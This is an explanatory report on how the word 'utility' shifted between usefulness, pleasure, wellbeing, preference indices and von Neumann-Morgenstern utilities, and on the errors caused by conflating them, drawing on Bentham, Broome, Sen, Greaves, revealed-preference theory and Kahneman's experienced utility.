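# The Meanings of "Utility" in Economics, Decision Theory and Philosophy, and the Errors Caused by Mixing Them

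## How one word came to name several things

Writers in economics, decision theory and moral philosophy use "utility" for several different quantities. It can mean a thing's usefulness, the pleasure it gives, or a person's wellbeing, meaning how good a life or an outcome is for that person. Since the 1930s, economists have mostly used it for a number that represents where an option ranks in someone's preferences. Decision theorists use it for a number whose probability-weighted average predicts what a person will choose under risk.

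An argument can begin with one meaning of "utility" and end with another. Suppose someone argues that rational people maximise utility, that utility is one's own happiness, and that rational people therefore pursue only their own happiness. Many economists would accept the first premise, and many nineteenth-century philosophers would have accepted the second, but the two groups would have meant different things by "utility", so the conclusion does not follow. This report examines how the word's history made this error easy to commit, which well-known arguments contain it, and whether some of the meanings coincide, as several serious writers believe.

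### From usefulness to pleasure

In ordinary English, "utility" means usefulness, and early economic writers used it that way. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Utility* begins with the Italian economist Ferdinando Galiani, who in 1750 defined *utilità* as "the capacity of a thing to procure us felicity". Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, took the word from David Hume and its connection with happiness, pleasure and pain from the French philosopher Helvétius, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham*.

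Bentham's definition still concerns usefulness. He calls utility a "property in any object" by which it tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", all of which, he added, come to the same thing in this context. On this definition, a fire has utility, but the person warming her hands at it has utility only so far as she is useful to somebody. Bentham's principle of utility judges actions by their usefulness in producing happiness. The philosopher and economist John Broome points out in *Utility* (1999) that Bentham's successor, John Stuart Mill, sometimes used "Utility" as a short name for the principle itself.

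Bentham came to regret choosing the word "utility". In a July 1822 note to his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he complained that it does not point to the ideas of pleasure and pain as clearly as "happiness" and "felicity" do. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry, late in life he called it "an unfortunately chosen word".

In 1833 the economist W. F. Lloyd wrote that corn has the same utility after an abundant harvest as in a famine. He meant that it is equally useful, because a sack of corn makes as much bread in either year. He said that the harvest changes the value of corn, which he described as "a feeling of the mind". A modern economist would agree but would use "utility" for what Lloyd called value, saying that an extra sack has less utility in a good year because people get less out of it.

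William Stanley Jevons brought Bentham's word into the foundations of economics in 1871 with *The theory of political economy*. He called pleasure and pain the "ultimate objects" of the economic calculus and described the problem of economics as maximising pleasure. In the same chapter he quoted Bentham's definition of utility and said it perfectly expressed the word's meaning in economics, provided that the "will or inclination" of the person concerned was the sole criterion of what is useful. The chapter therefore contains two tests of utility, pleasure and inclination, which can disagree. If a man is inclined to drink himself ill, the drink has utility by the test of inclination but may have very little by the test of pleasure over the week. Jevons also warned in his preface that economic debates naturally end in "logomachy", a fight about words, while nobody has settled how many meanings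 "value" has or "what kind of a quantity utility itself is".

After Jevons, as Broome describes, economists stopped using "utility" for a thing's tendency to produce good and began using it for the good produced. A person's utility came to mean her own good rather than her usefulness to others, and the word is still used this way.

### From pleasure to preference

The new economics of the 1870s relied on the principle that each extra unit of a commodity adds less utility than the one before. Taken literally, this principle implies that pleasure can be measured like length or weight. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth accepted this implication and looked forward to a "hedonimeter", an instrument for measuring pleasure. His contemporaries did not follow him, and economists began to look for a definition of utility that did not require such an instrument.

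The American economist Irving Fisher defined equal utility in terms of desire in his 1891 doctoral thesis, *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices*. Two pounds of sugar and ten yards of calico have equal utility for a person who has no desire for one to the exclusion of the other. This definition doesn't depend on how pleasant the sugar is. Vilfredo Pareto coined a separate word, "ophelimity", for the quality that makes people want a thing and so gives it a price. He hoped to keep "utility" for what really serves a society. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt the theory of consumer demand using only the order of a person's preferences, without referring to amounts of satisfaction.

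After that, utility was only an index. Economists now define a utility function as a rule that assigns a number to each option. The function represents a person's preferences if it gives one option a higher number than another exactly when she prefers the first. Broome observes in *Lessons from economics* that this makes it true by definition that a person's preferences maximise her utility. That statement therefore carries no information about what she wants or why.

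Several economists saw that the old word no longer suited the new idea. Fisher (1918), in *Is "Utility" the Most Suitable Term*, noted that beginners balk at hearing that an overcoat is no more truly useful than a necklace, or a grindstone than a roulette wheel, and that economists now had to discuss the marginal utility of a public utility. He proposed "wantability", measured in "wantabs". A. C. Pigou, the founder of welfare economics, preferred "desiredness". In a passage quoted by Benicourt (2008), in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*, he argued that the money a person will offer for a thing measures the strength of the desire for it, not the satisfaction that follows. None of these words caught on. Fisher had explained why when he wrote about Pareto's coined term. He said that a coined word has no associations and so cannot replace a familiar one.

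The familiar word remained useful because economists continued to give advice. David Friedman, in *The Ambiguity of "Utility"*, contrasts the philosopher's utility, which bears on how people should act, with the economist's, which describes how they will act. People tend to choose what makes them happy, so he expects the two to correspond fairly closely. When an economist concludes that a government ought to abolish tariffs, the argument often assumes that more utility in the economist's sense brings more in the philosopher's. Alfred Marshall, a utilitarian, stated that assumption openly, but later economists often did not.

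In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave "utility" another meaning in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They considered preferences among prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If a person's preferences among prospects satisfy certain axioms, the outcomes can be assigned numbers so that she always prefers the prospect with the higher probability-weighted average of those numbers. The numbers are called her von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, or vNM utilities. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *What's in a name*, Morgenstern realised that the name wrongly suggested a link with earlier economic research, but nobody thought of a better label. The prominent economists Paul Samuelson and William Baumol made that link, taking the book to claim that the utility of the older economists was measurable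 after all.

The confusion then spread to readings of an eighteenth-century paper. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli published, in Latin, a theory of choice under risk centred on what he called *emolumentum*. The journal *Econometrica* commissioned an English translation in 1952. The editor asked Baumol to check the economic terms, and Baumol found the first draft "almost completely unintelligible" and helped to revise it to match the vocabulary of the economic controversies of the time. The revised translation used "utility" for *emolumentum*. Broome considers this a bad translation and prefers "good", "benefit" or "wellbeing". According to the Institute's account, Bernoulli instead meant the purchasing power of a sum of money. Since 1954, English readers have found a modern technical term in Bernoulli's paper, which encourages them to think that he and von Neumann were measuring the same thing.

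### What the numbers allow

Whether two senses of utility coincide depends partly on what their numbers mean, and numbers can carry more or less information.

Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. Assigning 3 to coffee, 2 to tea and 1 to water represents her ranking, but 100, 2 and 1 represent it equally well. The gap between coffee and tea is 1 in the first set and 98 in the second, so the size of the gap means nothing. Such numbers are ordinal, meaning that only their order carries information and any other numbers in the same order can replace them.

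Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit are cardinal, which means that ratios of differences are meaningful but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Three days at 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are at 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second increase is twice the first on both scales, since the increases are 10 and 20 degrees in Celsius and 18 and 36 in Fahrenheit. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit involves multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. This is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every number by the same positive constant and adds the same constant to each. A cardinal utility *u* can likewise be replaced by *au* + *b*, provided that *a* is positive. Ratios of the levels themselves are not preserved, since 20 is double 10 but 68 is not double 50. We therefore cannot say on either scale that one day is twice as hot as another, or that one outcome has twice the utility of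 another if utility is merely cardinal.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also compared utility to temperature. At first, they wrote, temperature was a number defined only up to any order-preserving change, since people could say little more than which of two things was hotter. Thermometry then narrowed the permitted changes to linear ones, and they thought utility was in a similar position. The comparison leaves open whether a new method of measurement reveals the true sizes of steps that people had in mind all along, or picks out one scale where several would have fitted the old usage equally well.

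An example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, illustrates the second possibility. A team has to store cubic packages of various sizes in a room with several doorways. One member asks whether a package that is twice as big needs a doorway that is twice as wide. The ordinary meaning of "size" determines which of two cubes is bigger, but leaves open whether "twice as big" means twice the side, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. The doorway needs to be twice as wide if it means twice the side, but only about 1.41 times as wide if it means twice the face area, and about 1.26 times if it means twice the volume.

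The difference is plain with three cubes whose sides are 1, 2 and 3 metres:

| Measure of size | Small | Middle | Large | The two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side (m) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Face area (m²) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 3 and 5 |
| Volume (m³) | 1 | 8 | 27 | 7 and 19 |

Each row is a valid measurement of the cubes, and the cubes come in the same order in every row. But the middle cube is halfway between the others in only some rows. Two quantities can therefore put things in the same order and still be different cardinal quantities, so evidence that they give the same order does not show that they match in any other way.

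All of these numbers could describe a single person, but adding utilities across people also requires a common unit. Suppose a policy raises Ann's utility from 0 to 10 and lowers Ben's from 10 to 4. The total rises from 10 to 14. But if Ben's scale is merely cardinal, its unit is arbitrary, so we can double all his numbers. His utility then falls from 20 to 8, and the total falls from 20 to 18, although nothing about Ann or Ben has changed. The two scales can share a unit only if there is a fact about whether Ann's gain is larger than Ben's loss. If they do share one, anyone who doubles Ben's numbers must double Ann's too.

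To say that Ben is worse off than Ann, we need a common unit and a point at which their scales line up. Without that point, we could add 100 to all of Ben's numbers, which would put him far above Ann without changing any of the gains or losses. Greaves separates the problem of fixing the size of the steps within one life from the problem of fixing a common unit between lives. Solving the first does not solve the second, and vNM utilities derived separately from each person's preferences offer a solution only to the first.

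### Six senses side by side

Computer scientists have added another sense, often using "utility function" for the objective that a designer writes into an artificial agent. The function scores outcomes, and the program is designed to achieve high scores. The designer may intend the scores to track somebody's wellbeing, somebody's preferences or only the number of parcels delivered, but the program uses the scores in the same way whatever they are meant to track.

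| Sense of "utility" | What fixes the numbers | Which comparisons they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | How much of some good a thing tends to produce | Whatever comparisons the scale for that good allows |
| Pleasure | How pleasant or unpleasant an experience is | More and less within one person. Edgeworth believed in amounts and in comparisons between people. Others doubt both |
| Wellbeing | Whatever in fact makes a life good for the person living it | Better and worse for one person. Adding wellbeing across people also requires cardinal numbers and a common unit, and philosophers dispute whether it has them |
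| Index of preference | A person's ranking of options | Order only, and only within one person |
| vNM utility | A person's ranking of prospects, provided that it satisfies the axioms | Order and ratios of differences within one person. No natural zero, no natural unit, no comparison between people |
| Objective of an artificial agent | The designer's formula or program | Order of outcomes, and ratios of differences if the agent maximises the average score under uncertainty. No comparison with other agents unless the designer supplies one |

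The first three rows concern things that might be good for somebody, and the other three do not, or at least not by definition. A person may prefer an option because it is good for her children or because she has misread the label, and the option still gets the higher number. The third and fifth rows are the hardest to keep apart, because each concerns a single person and many writers treat both as cardinal. In recent decades psychologists have measured what they call pleasure and wellbeing, and one of them, Daniel Kahneman, drew further distinctions. This work adds to the list but does not change its structure.

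### Whether to give the word up

By 1990 philosophers and economists were complaining about the word again. Haslett (1990), in *What is Utility?*, offered social scientists a better understanding of the concept and expected this to clarify what is in people's interests. Broome (1991), in *Utility*, objected to using the word at all for a person's good. He repeated the objection in *Lessons from economics* because many moral philosophers had by then adopted that usage.

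Broome argues that nobody loses anything by giving up "utility" in this sense, because English already has "good", "wellbeing", "benefit" and "better for". He also argues that using the word in two senses leads people into mistakes. When economists judge policies, they often write the value of a state of affairs as a function of everyone's utilities, and they call the function "utilitarian" if it simply adds them up. Utility must mean wellbeing here, since utilitarianism is a view about the sum of wellbeing. When the same economists explain behaviour, they use utility to represent preferences. He thinks the shared word encourages them to assume that whatever a person prefers is better for her.

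Broome regards a second mistake as more serious. A person who prefers the prospect with the higher average vNM utility will be indifferent between one unit of it for certain and an even chance of two units or none. This follows from how the numbers are defined. Replacing "utility" with "good" turns the statement into a claim about value, that one unit of good for certain is no better for a person than an even chance of two units or none. The definition does not support that claim, and Broome finds it implausible on its face.

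Broome's best evidence that the word caused the mistake is a 1975 passage by John Harsanyi, an economist who used vNM utilities to argue for utilitarianism. Harsanyi denied that a vNM utility function merely shows a person's attitude to risk. "As its name shows," he wrote, "it is a utility function", and he went on to say that its main task is to indicate how much subjective importance the person gives to various goals. He was inferring what the function measures from what it is called. Broome replies that the name would not show this even if names could show such things, because in ordinary English "utility" means usefulness. The evidence about economists in general is weaker. Broome calls verbal confusion the most likely explanation of why they accepted the claim about value, but he also reports that Bernoulli seems to have accepted it in 1738, writing in Latin with a word that had no second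 technical meaning. People can evidently make the assumption without being misled by the vocabulary, so changing the vocabulary would remove only one cause of the mistake.

Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, replied within the year in *Utility: Ideas and Terminology* (1991), and Broome answered in *A Reply to Sen* (1991). Sen had long treated "utility" as having several legitimate meanings. He had published *Plural Utility* in 1980, and in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he wrote that the term has "meanings of its own, defined by utilitarians". His books distinguish classical utilitarianism, which defines utility as pleasure or happiness, from modern forms, which define it as the fulfilment of desire or some representation of a person's choices. On this approach, a writer may keep the word but must say which meaning is intended.

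Benicourt objects that the approach gets the history wrong. Sen traced the desire-fulfilment version back to Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, but Benicourt quotes Sidgwick defining the greatest happiness as the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, as Bentham and Mill would have. She thinks desire-fulfilment came from economics, where utility was a working assumption about behaviour and never a standard of right and wrong. Her quotations are good evidence about Sidgwick, but not about the twentieth-century utilitarians on Sen's list, including Harsanyi, for whom utility did come to depend on what people prefer.

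Greaves has since offered a different kind of defence, which covers "well-being" and "welfare" as well as "utility". She suggests that before the 1940s these words worked like "big" applied to cubes, which ranks them without fixing how much bigger one is than another. Usage settled, at least for the sake of argument, which lives were better for the people living them, but not how the differences between lives compared in size. If so, a later theorist may stipulate a scale, just as relativity textbooks stipulate that "mass" means rest mass, although Newton's followers had no occasion to distinguish rest mass from any other kind. But the new usage, she says, may settle only what the old usage left open. A theorist may not, for example, define "the eradication of poverty" as the possession of a powerful particle accelerator and then claim that poverty has ended.

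Greaves holds the historical part of this only tentatively, and Broome is closer to her position than his advice might suggest. In a passage she quotes, he doubts that people have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another. Her defence would not work for the argument about rational people and happiness, because people ordinarily distinguish what a person wants from what makes her happy. It might work for Harsanyi, though he would still be open to criticism for never telling his readers that he was stipulating anything.

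## Utility as a summary of choices or preferences

When economists define utility as an index of preference, they assume that some set of numbers fits the person's preferences, but some preferences can't be represented this way. The conditions for such numbers to exist are simple when the person is ranking a finite number of options, such as the drinks on a menu.

### From a ranking to numbers

A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. For example, if she ranks coffee at least as high as tea, and tea at least as high as water, she also ranks coffee at least as high as water. According to the ordinal representation theorem, preferences over finitely many options have a utility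 function exactly when they are complete and transitive.

To prove this, we can give each drink a number by counting the drinks on the menu, including itself, that the person ranks no higher than it. For the woman who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, this gives 3, 2 and 1, although 100, 2 and 1 would predict the same choice from every menu. The method works for any finite menu. If she prefers coffee to tea, then by transitivity every drink that counts towards tea's number also counts towards coffee's. Coffee also counts towards its own number but not towards tea's, so coffee's number is higher. Conversely, numbers are always comparable and never run in a circle, so a person who cannot compare two drinks, or whose preferences run in a circle, has no utility function.

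Infinite sets of options need a further condition. Suppose a patient ranks treatments by how long she will live, and considers comfort only when two treatments would give her equally long lives. Such a ranking is called lexical, because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Suppose also that a life can have any length up to a hundred years, and that for each length there is a comfortable treatment and an uncomfortable one. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it. For each length of life, the function would have to give the comfortable treatment a higher number than the uncomfortable one, leaving a gap between the two numbers. No two gaps could overlap, because she prefers any longer life to any shorter one. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many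 fractions as lengths of life. This is impossible, because there are more possible lengths of life than fractions.

Economists usually exclude such rankings by assuming that preferences are continuous. This means that if a person prefers A to B, she also prefers any option close enough to A to any option close enough to B. The patient's preferences violate this assumption because she prefers ten comfortable years to ten uncomfortable years, but would choose the uncomfortable years if they lasted one second longer. She knows exactly what she wants, but no utility function represents her preferences, so a person can have preferences without having a utility function.

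People also make the opposite mistake and find a preference in the numbers where the person has none. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, imagines someone whose taste for comfort over excitement grows with age. If *c* is her comfort, *e* her excitement and *t* her age, this function represents her preferences:

*U* = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*

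Dividing it by *t*/100 gives another function, which ranks every mixture of comfort and excitement the same way at any given age:

*V* = log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*

Suppose she has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement. Between the ages of 40 and 50, *U* rises from about 3.85 to 3.89 and *V* falls from about 9.63 to 7.78. Neither change shows whether she likes getting older. Her age causes her preferences, but the functions do not represent any preferences about age.

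Broome found a published case of the mistake in a 1978 model of addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari. In Broome's simple version, a drinker's utility today is *w₁w₂* + *b₂*, where *w₁* is the whisky she drank earlier and *w₂* and *b₂* are today's whisky and bread. This number increases with *w₁*, and in his model Yaari counted the increase as good for her, other things being equal. But *w₂* + *b₂*/*w₁* represents the same preferences between whisky and bread, and it decreases with *w₁*.

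### Reading a ranking from what people buy

In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to start from what people buy instead of the ranking. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) recounts that he wanted to rid economics of "the last vestiges of utility analysis", mainly because most economists thought that nobody could measure utility. Purchases, unlike preferences, are observable, so Samuelson looked for a condition on purchases that could replace the older theory.

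His condition is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she does not buy B on another occasion when she could have afforded A. Here is a shopper who violates it, with prices in pounds:

| | Price of a coffee | Price of a tea | What she buys | Cost of 4 coffees and 2 teas | Cost of 2 coffees and 4 teas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
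| Week 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 coffees and 2 teas | 10 | 8 |
| Week 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 coffees and 4 teas | 8 | 10 |

In each week she could have bought the other week's basket and had £2 left. If she would always rather have more than less, no single ranking fits her choices in both weeks. That does not make her irrational, since she may have had guests in the first week or stopped liking coffee by the second.

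The weak axiom rules out direct reversals like this one but not longer cycles. Suppose a man, offered two drinks at a time, chooses coffee over tea, tea over water, and water over coffee. He never reverses a choice between the same two drinks, but no ranking fits all three choices. If we offered him all three drinks at once, any choice would violate the weak axiom, because he has already passed over each drink for one of the others. But shop records may not include such a choice. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom, which rules out cycles of any length.

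Houthakker proved that a shopper who satisfies his axiom buys as if she were maximising an ordinal utility function. Samuelson's weak axiom does not guarantee this. Suppose that whenever a price goes up, we give the shopper just enough money to make up for it. If she is maximising a utility function, a small rise in the price of tea changes her purchases of coffee by as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes her purchases of tea. The weak axiom does not imply this symmetry. Beck reports that Samuelson at first doubted whether the symmetry was important, but declared after Houthakker's proof that he had always wanted a theory with all the empirical implications of ordinal utility. The programme had been meant to abolish utility, but it ended up showing when economists may use it. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

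A utility function that summarises a person's choices need not measure her own pleasure or benefit. If she shops for a sick neighbour and follows the neighbour's priorities exactly, her purchases can satisfy Houthakker's axiom. They then have a utility function, but it represents the neighbour's priorities.

The result also has empirical content. With three drinks there are four menus of two or more, and 24 ways of picking one drink from each menu. Only six of these fit a strict ranking, so finding that someone's choices fit one is informative. With ten drinks there are 1,013 menus of two or more, and one ranking of the ten predicts the choice from each. Economists use utility functions in this way when they fit a function to observed choices and use it to predict choices they have not observed. By definition, a person with a ranking maximises the utility that represents it, but whether her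 choices follow a single ranking is a matter of fact.

### Behaviourists and mentalists

Samuelson's method leaves open what a preference is. Beck distinguishes the method from two claims that are often given the same name. The first is that economists should use no evidence except people's choices. The second is that a preference, in economics, is only a pattern of choice. People who accept the second claim can be called behaviourists, and Beck cites Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, as its most notorious supporters. Bryan Caplan, who criticises them in *A Verdict on Mindless Economics*, grants that their best material rests on the sensible observation that results from one field cannot contradict claims in another field about something else. For example, a brain scan cannot refute an economist's claim that is only about what people choose.

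Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind that cause choices. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons, which physicists cannot see but treat as real. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a person's ranking of options based on everything she considers relevant. In this sense, a father who would enjoy staying in bed but gets up to watch his daughter play football prefers going to the match.

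The behaviourist claim applies only to how economists use the word "preference" in their work. Beck points out that a behaviourist about economics can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean a state of mind, as long as she remembers that she uses the word differently as an economist.

Beck also lists what the philosopher Johanna Thoma finds attractive in the behaviourist view. It keeps economics separate from psychology, it does not depend on disputed theories of how people decide, and it applies however a decision is made. Beck answers that Dietrich and List's mentalism has the same advantages. Dietrich and List are functionalists, who identify a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. A functionalist can therefore talk about preferences without knowing how the brain produces them.

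### Beliefs, menus and things nobody chooses

The most common objection from mentalists is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In an example that Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam prefers wasabi would make bad predictions about his next meal. If we need to know what Sam believes before we can tell what he prefers, his preference cannot simply be his choice.

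Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs are needed but puts them into the description of the options. According to Beck, Thoma requires the description to fit what the person believes about her options and to include any feature that would change her choice if she believed it was present or absent. Under these conditions, Sam chose what he took to be avocado cream, and his preference can still be a pattern of choice among options described in this way. Beck replies that a feature changes someone's choice only because her preferences respond to it, and that Thoma's descriptions therefore already depend on information about preferences.

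That objection is weaker than it looks, because Thoma's test concerns only whether the choice would change, and a behaviourist can apply it without saying why it would. But Sam's case does refute the claim that choices are the only evidence economists need, because his choice doesn't show what he thought was on the spoon. Beck's other example, from the philosopher Francesco Guala, supports the same conclusion. Tony and Vince both give nothing towards a Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to happen but believes that nobody else will pay, while Vince hates fairs. Tony's regret is good evidence that he would give if others did, but an economist who looked only at what the two men gave would ignore it.

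Amartya Sen used the example of a polite dinner guest to raise a different difficulty. When the fruit basket reaches her with one apple in it, she takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. When it reaches her with two, she takes an apple, even though she could again have taken nothing. Her choices make perfect sense, but they violate the weak axiom. Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent from the choices alone, because we also need to know what the person is trying to do.

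The usual reply is to describe her options more finely. She ranks taking an apple and leaving another above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple. This restores a consistent ranking, but an economist who may redescribe the options after every awkward choice can never find a violation. For example, the shopper in the table could be described as preferring coffee-in-week-1 and tea-in-week-2. A redescription is useful only if it predicts something new. If the guest is being polite, she will probably leave the last biscuit too, but adding dates to the shopper's options doesn't help predict the choice in week 3.

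Finely described options cause trouble for mentalists too. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma describes someone who drinks coffee one day for the taste and tea the next to calm her nerves before an important meeting. To be consistent, her ranking must cover options such as tea before an important meeting and coffee on a quiet day. Thoma doubts that people usually form such detailed preferences before they choose. On the quiet day, the woman just likes the taste of coffee. Beck replies that a mentalist can count the whole mechanism behind both choices as her preference, including the parts she is unaware of. This reply works, but it allows her to have a preference that she has never had in mind.

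People also have preferences about things they never choose. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marty, who may prefer that Apple stock double in value, or that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. Game theorists need such preferences. A firm deciding whether to enter a market has to rank a price war against peaceful competition, although its rival will decide which happens. The economist Burkhard Schipper argues against Gul and Pesendorfer that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

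Behaviourists can answer that Marty would choose to prevent the hurricane if he could. Hausman replies that a disposition to choose is already a mentalist preference, because it depends on what Marty would believe about his options. Conversely, Christopher Clarke argues in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* that functionalist claims about preferences collapse into claims about dispositions to respond to inputs with outputs. If both are right, a behaviourist who admits beliefs and hypothetical choices has little reason to disagree with a functionalist about which preferences people have, though they can still disagree about whether preferences explain anything.

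### Whether utility explains a choice

Suppose an economist says that a woman chose coffee because it had more utility for her. If utility only summarises her choices, the economist assigned coffee a higher utility because she chose it, so that utility cannot explain why she did. The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this mistake the causal utility fallacy in *Rational Decisions*.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, defends behaviourists using the unificationist view of explanation, on which we explain events by fitting many of them into a few patterns and need not identify their causes. Saying that the woman prefers coffee then explains this morning's cup by placing it in a pattern with hundreds of others. We learn that the choice was not a whim, but not what produced the pattern.

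Beck argues that something must have produced the pattern in a person's choices. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea, and would also choose a ticket that might win her a coffee over one that might win her a tea. If someone bumped her elbow and her hand landed on the tea, nobody would expect her to switch tickets as well. The two choices go together because something in her causes both, and a mentalist can call that cause her preference.

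Beck admits that citing a preference explains little about a single choice of coffee. It explains more about a long run of choices. An observer who sees Thoma's coffee drinker only on quiet days might conclude that she always prefers coffee to tea. That ranking accurately summarizes the choices he has seen, but it is wrong about what makes her choose, because she would drink tea on the morning of a meeting.

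The utility numbers do not help explain her choice. If her preference for coffee explains it, adding that coffee scores 3 and tea scores 2 only repeats that she prefers coffee, and changing the 3 to 100 makes the explanation no stronger. A number can be a cause in a machine that computes one, such as a chess program that scores each move and plays the one with the highest score. Something similar may happen in people, but the representation theorem is no evidence that it does, since the numbers exist for any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options, however the person arrived at it. An economist who says that the woman chose coffee because she expected to enjoy it more has offered a real explanation, which could be wrong, but that explanation is about pleasure, which her ranking alone does not measure.

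## Utility as pleasure and as wellbeing

Someone who says an outcome has more utility for a woman may mean that it would feel better to her, that it would be better for her, or that she prefers it. Often all three are true. If she prefers coffee to tea because she enjoys it more, and the choice affects nothing else, coffee is probably better for her too. But any of the three can be true when the other two are false.

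### A dying patient and an absent son

Friedman asks his readers to imagine that they will die in six months. They could learn this several months ahead, as cancer patients often do, or die without warning. Most people would find those months of knowing very unpleasant, so not knowing would feel better. Friedman still thinks many of us would tell our doctors we wanted to know, because we have things to say to our children and projects to finish. A close friend of his spent much of his last few months putting a cluttered house in order for his wife and daughters.

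A patient who asks to know prefers the outcome that feels worse, but we can't yet infer from her preference which outcome is better for her. If she wants to know so that she has time to finish a book, we may think knowing is better for her despite the misery. If she wants to know only to save her daughters from sorting through her papers, we may think she is giving up some of her own good for theirs.

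To settle the question we need a theory of wellbeing. Hedonists hold that only the pleasantness of a person's experiences makes her life good for her. The patient's life as a whole would feel better if she didn't know, so they conclude that she is better off not knowing. Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that a person's life goes better when she gets more of what she wants. The patient prefers to know, so they conclude that she is better off knowing. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them, so neither her feelings nor her preferences settle what is better for her. Most of them also put pleasure on the list, so they have to weigh the bad months against the finished book.

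Suppose two women each give up a baby son for adoption, want him to have a happy life, and never hear of him again. One son is happy and the other is miserable, but the women's lives feel exactly the same from the inside. Hedonists must say that the women are equally well off, while preference-satisfaction theorists who count every preference must say that the happy son's mother is better off, because she got what she wanted.

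Anyone who finds that hard to believe can count only preferences about a person's own life, though it is unclear whether a mother's wish for her son is one of these. The restriction also helps with the man who tidied his house. If getting what they wanted always made people better off, nobody could knowingly sacrifice their own good for someone else's. Other theorists count only the preferences a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. Both changes make the theory more plausible but weaken the connection between wellbeing and people's actual choices, which are what economists observe.

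A hedonist who wants to join all three claims needs to add that people prefer whatever will feel best to them. Bentham seems to have believed this. He called pain and pleasure our "sovereign masters" and held that they show us what we ought to do and also determine what we will do. The claim that they determine what we will do is psychological, so experiments can test it.

### Adding up the moments of an experience

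Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, used "experienced utility" for how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, which they took to be Bentham's meaning. They used "decision utility" for the weight an outcome has in a decision, as inferred from choices.

According to Kahneman and his co-authors, economists thought they didn't need to measure pleasure, because rational people who want pleasure will choose whatever brings them the most. As a counterexample, the co-authors imagined a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. The left one gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have the same decision utility for him, but the left one has much lower experienced utility, which an economist who looked only at his choices would never discover.

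Experiences last for some time, so we need to know whether we are measuring a moment or a whole episode. Instant utility is how pleasant or unpleasant a moment is, usually as the person reports it at the time. Remembered utility is her evaluation of the whole episode when she looks back on it. Total utility also concerns the whole episode, but a researcher calculates it from the record of instant utility, not from her memory. Predicted utility is how pleasant she expects the episode to be.

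Calculating total utility means adding up moments, and Kahneman and colleagues worked out when this makes sense. They assumed three conditions. Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged. Making any moment more pleasant never lowers the total. And if we replace one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total, the total for the whole episode goes up. Given some technical assumptions, they proved that these conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

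∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*

Here *u*(*t*) is the instant utility at time *t*. The function *v* converts instant utility into a value that never falls as instant utility rises and is zero for a neutral moment. The integral adds up these values over the episode.

Suppose that a boy has a splinter in his finger. A quick way of removing it gives him three minutes of mild pain, which he rates at −2, and one minute of sharper pain, which he rates at −5. Afterwards he spends four minutes eating an ice cream, at +1. If we take his ratings at face value, the total is

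(3 × −2) + (1 × −5) + (4 × 1) = −7

A slower method gives him six minutes of mild pain and no sharp pain, followed by the same ice cream:

(6 × −2) + (4 × 1) = −8

The quick method gives a slightly higher total. Eating the ice cream first would give the same total, unless dreading the needle made him enjoy it less. That would lower his ratings for those four minutes, and so the total.

This sum needs a scale with a real zero, and the zero on a cardinal scale is arbitrary. If we add 3 to every rating, the quick method scores 17 and the slow one 22, so the order reverses, because the slow episode lasts two minutes longer and every extra minute now adds another 3 points. Kahneman and colleagues argue that experience supplies a real zero, and compare it to temperature. If you put one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, both hands will eventually feel neither hot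 nor cold. The researchers think "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" is an equally recognisable state.

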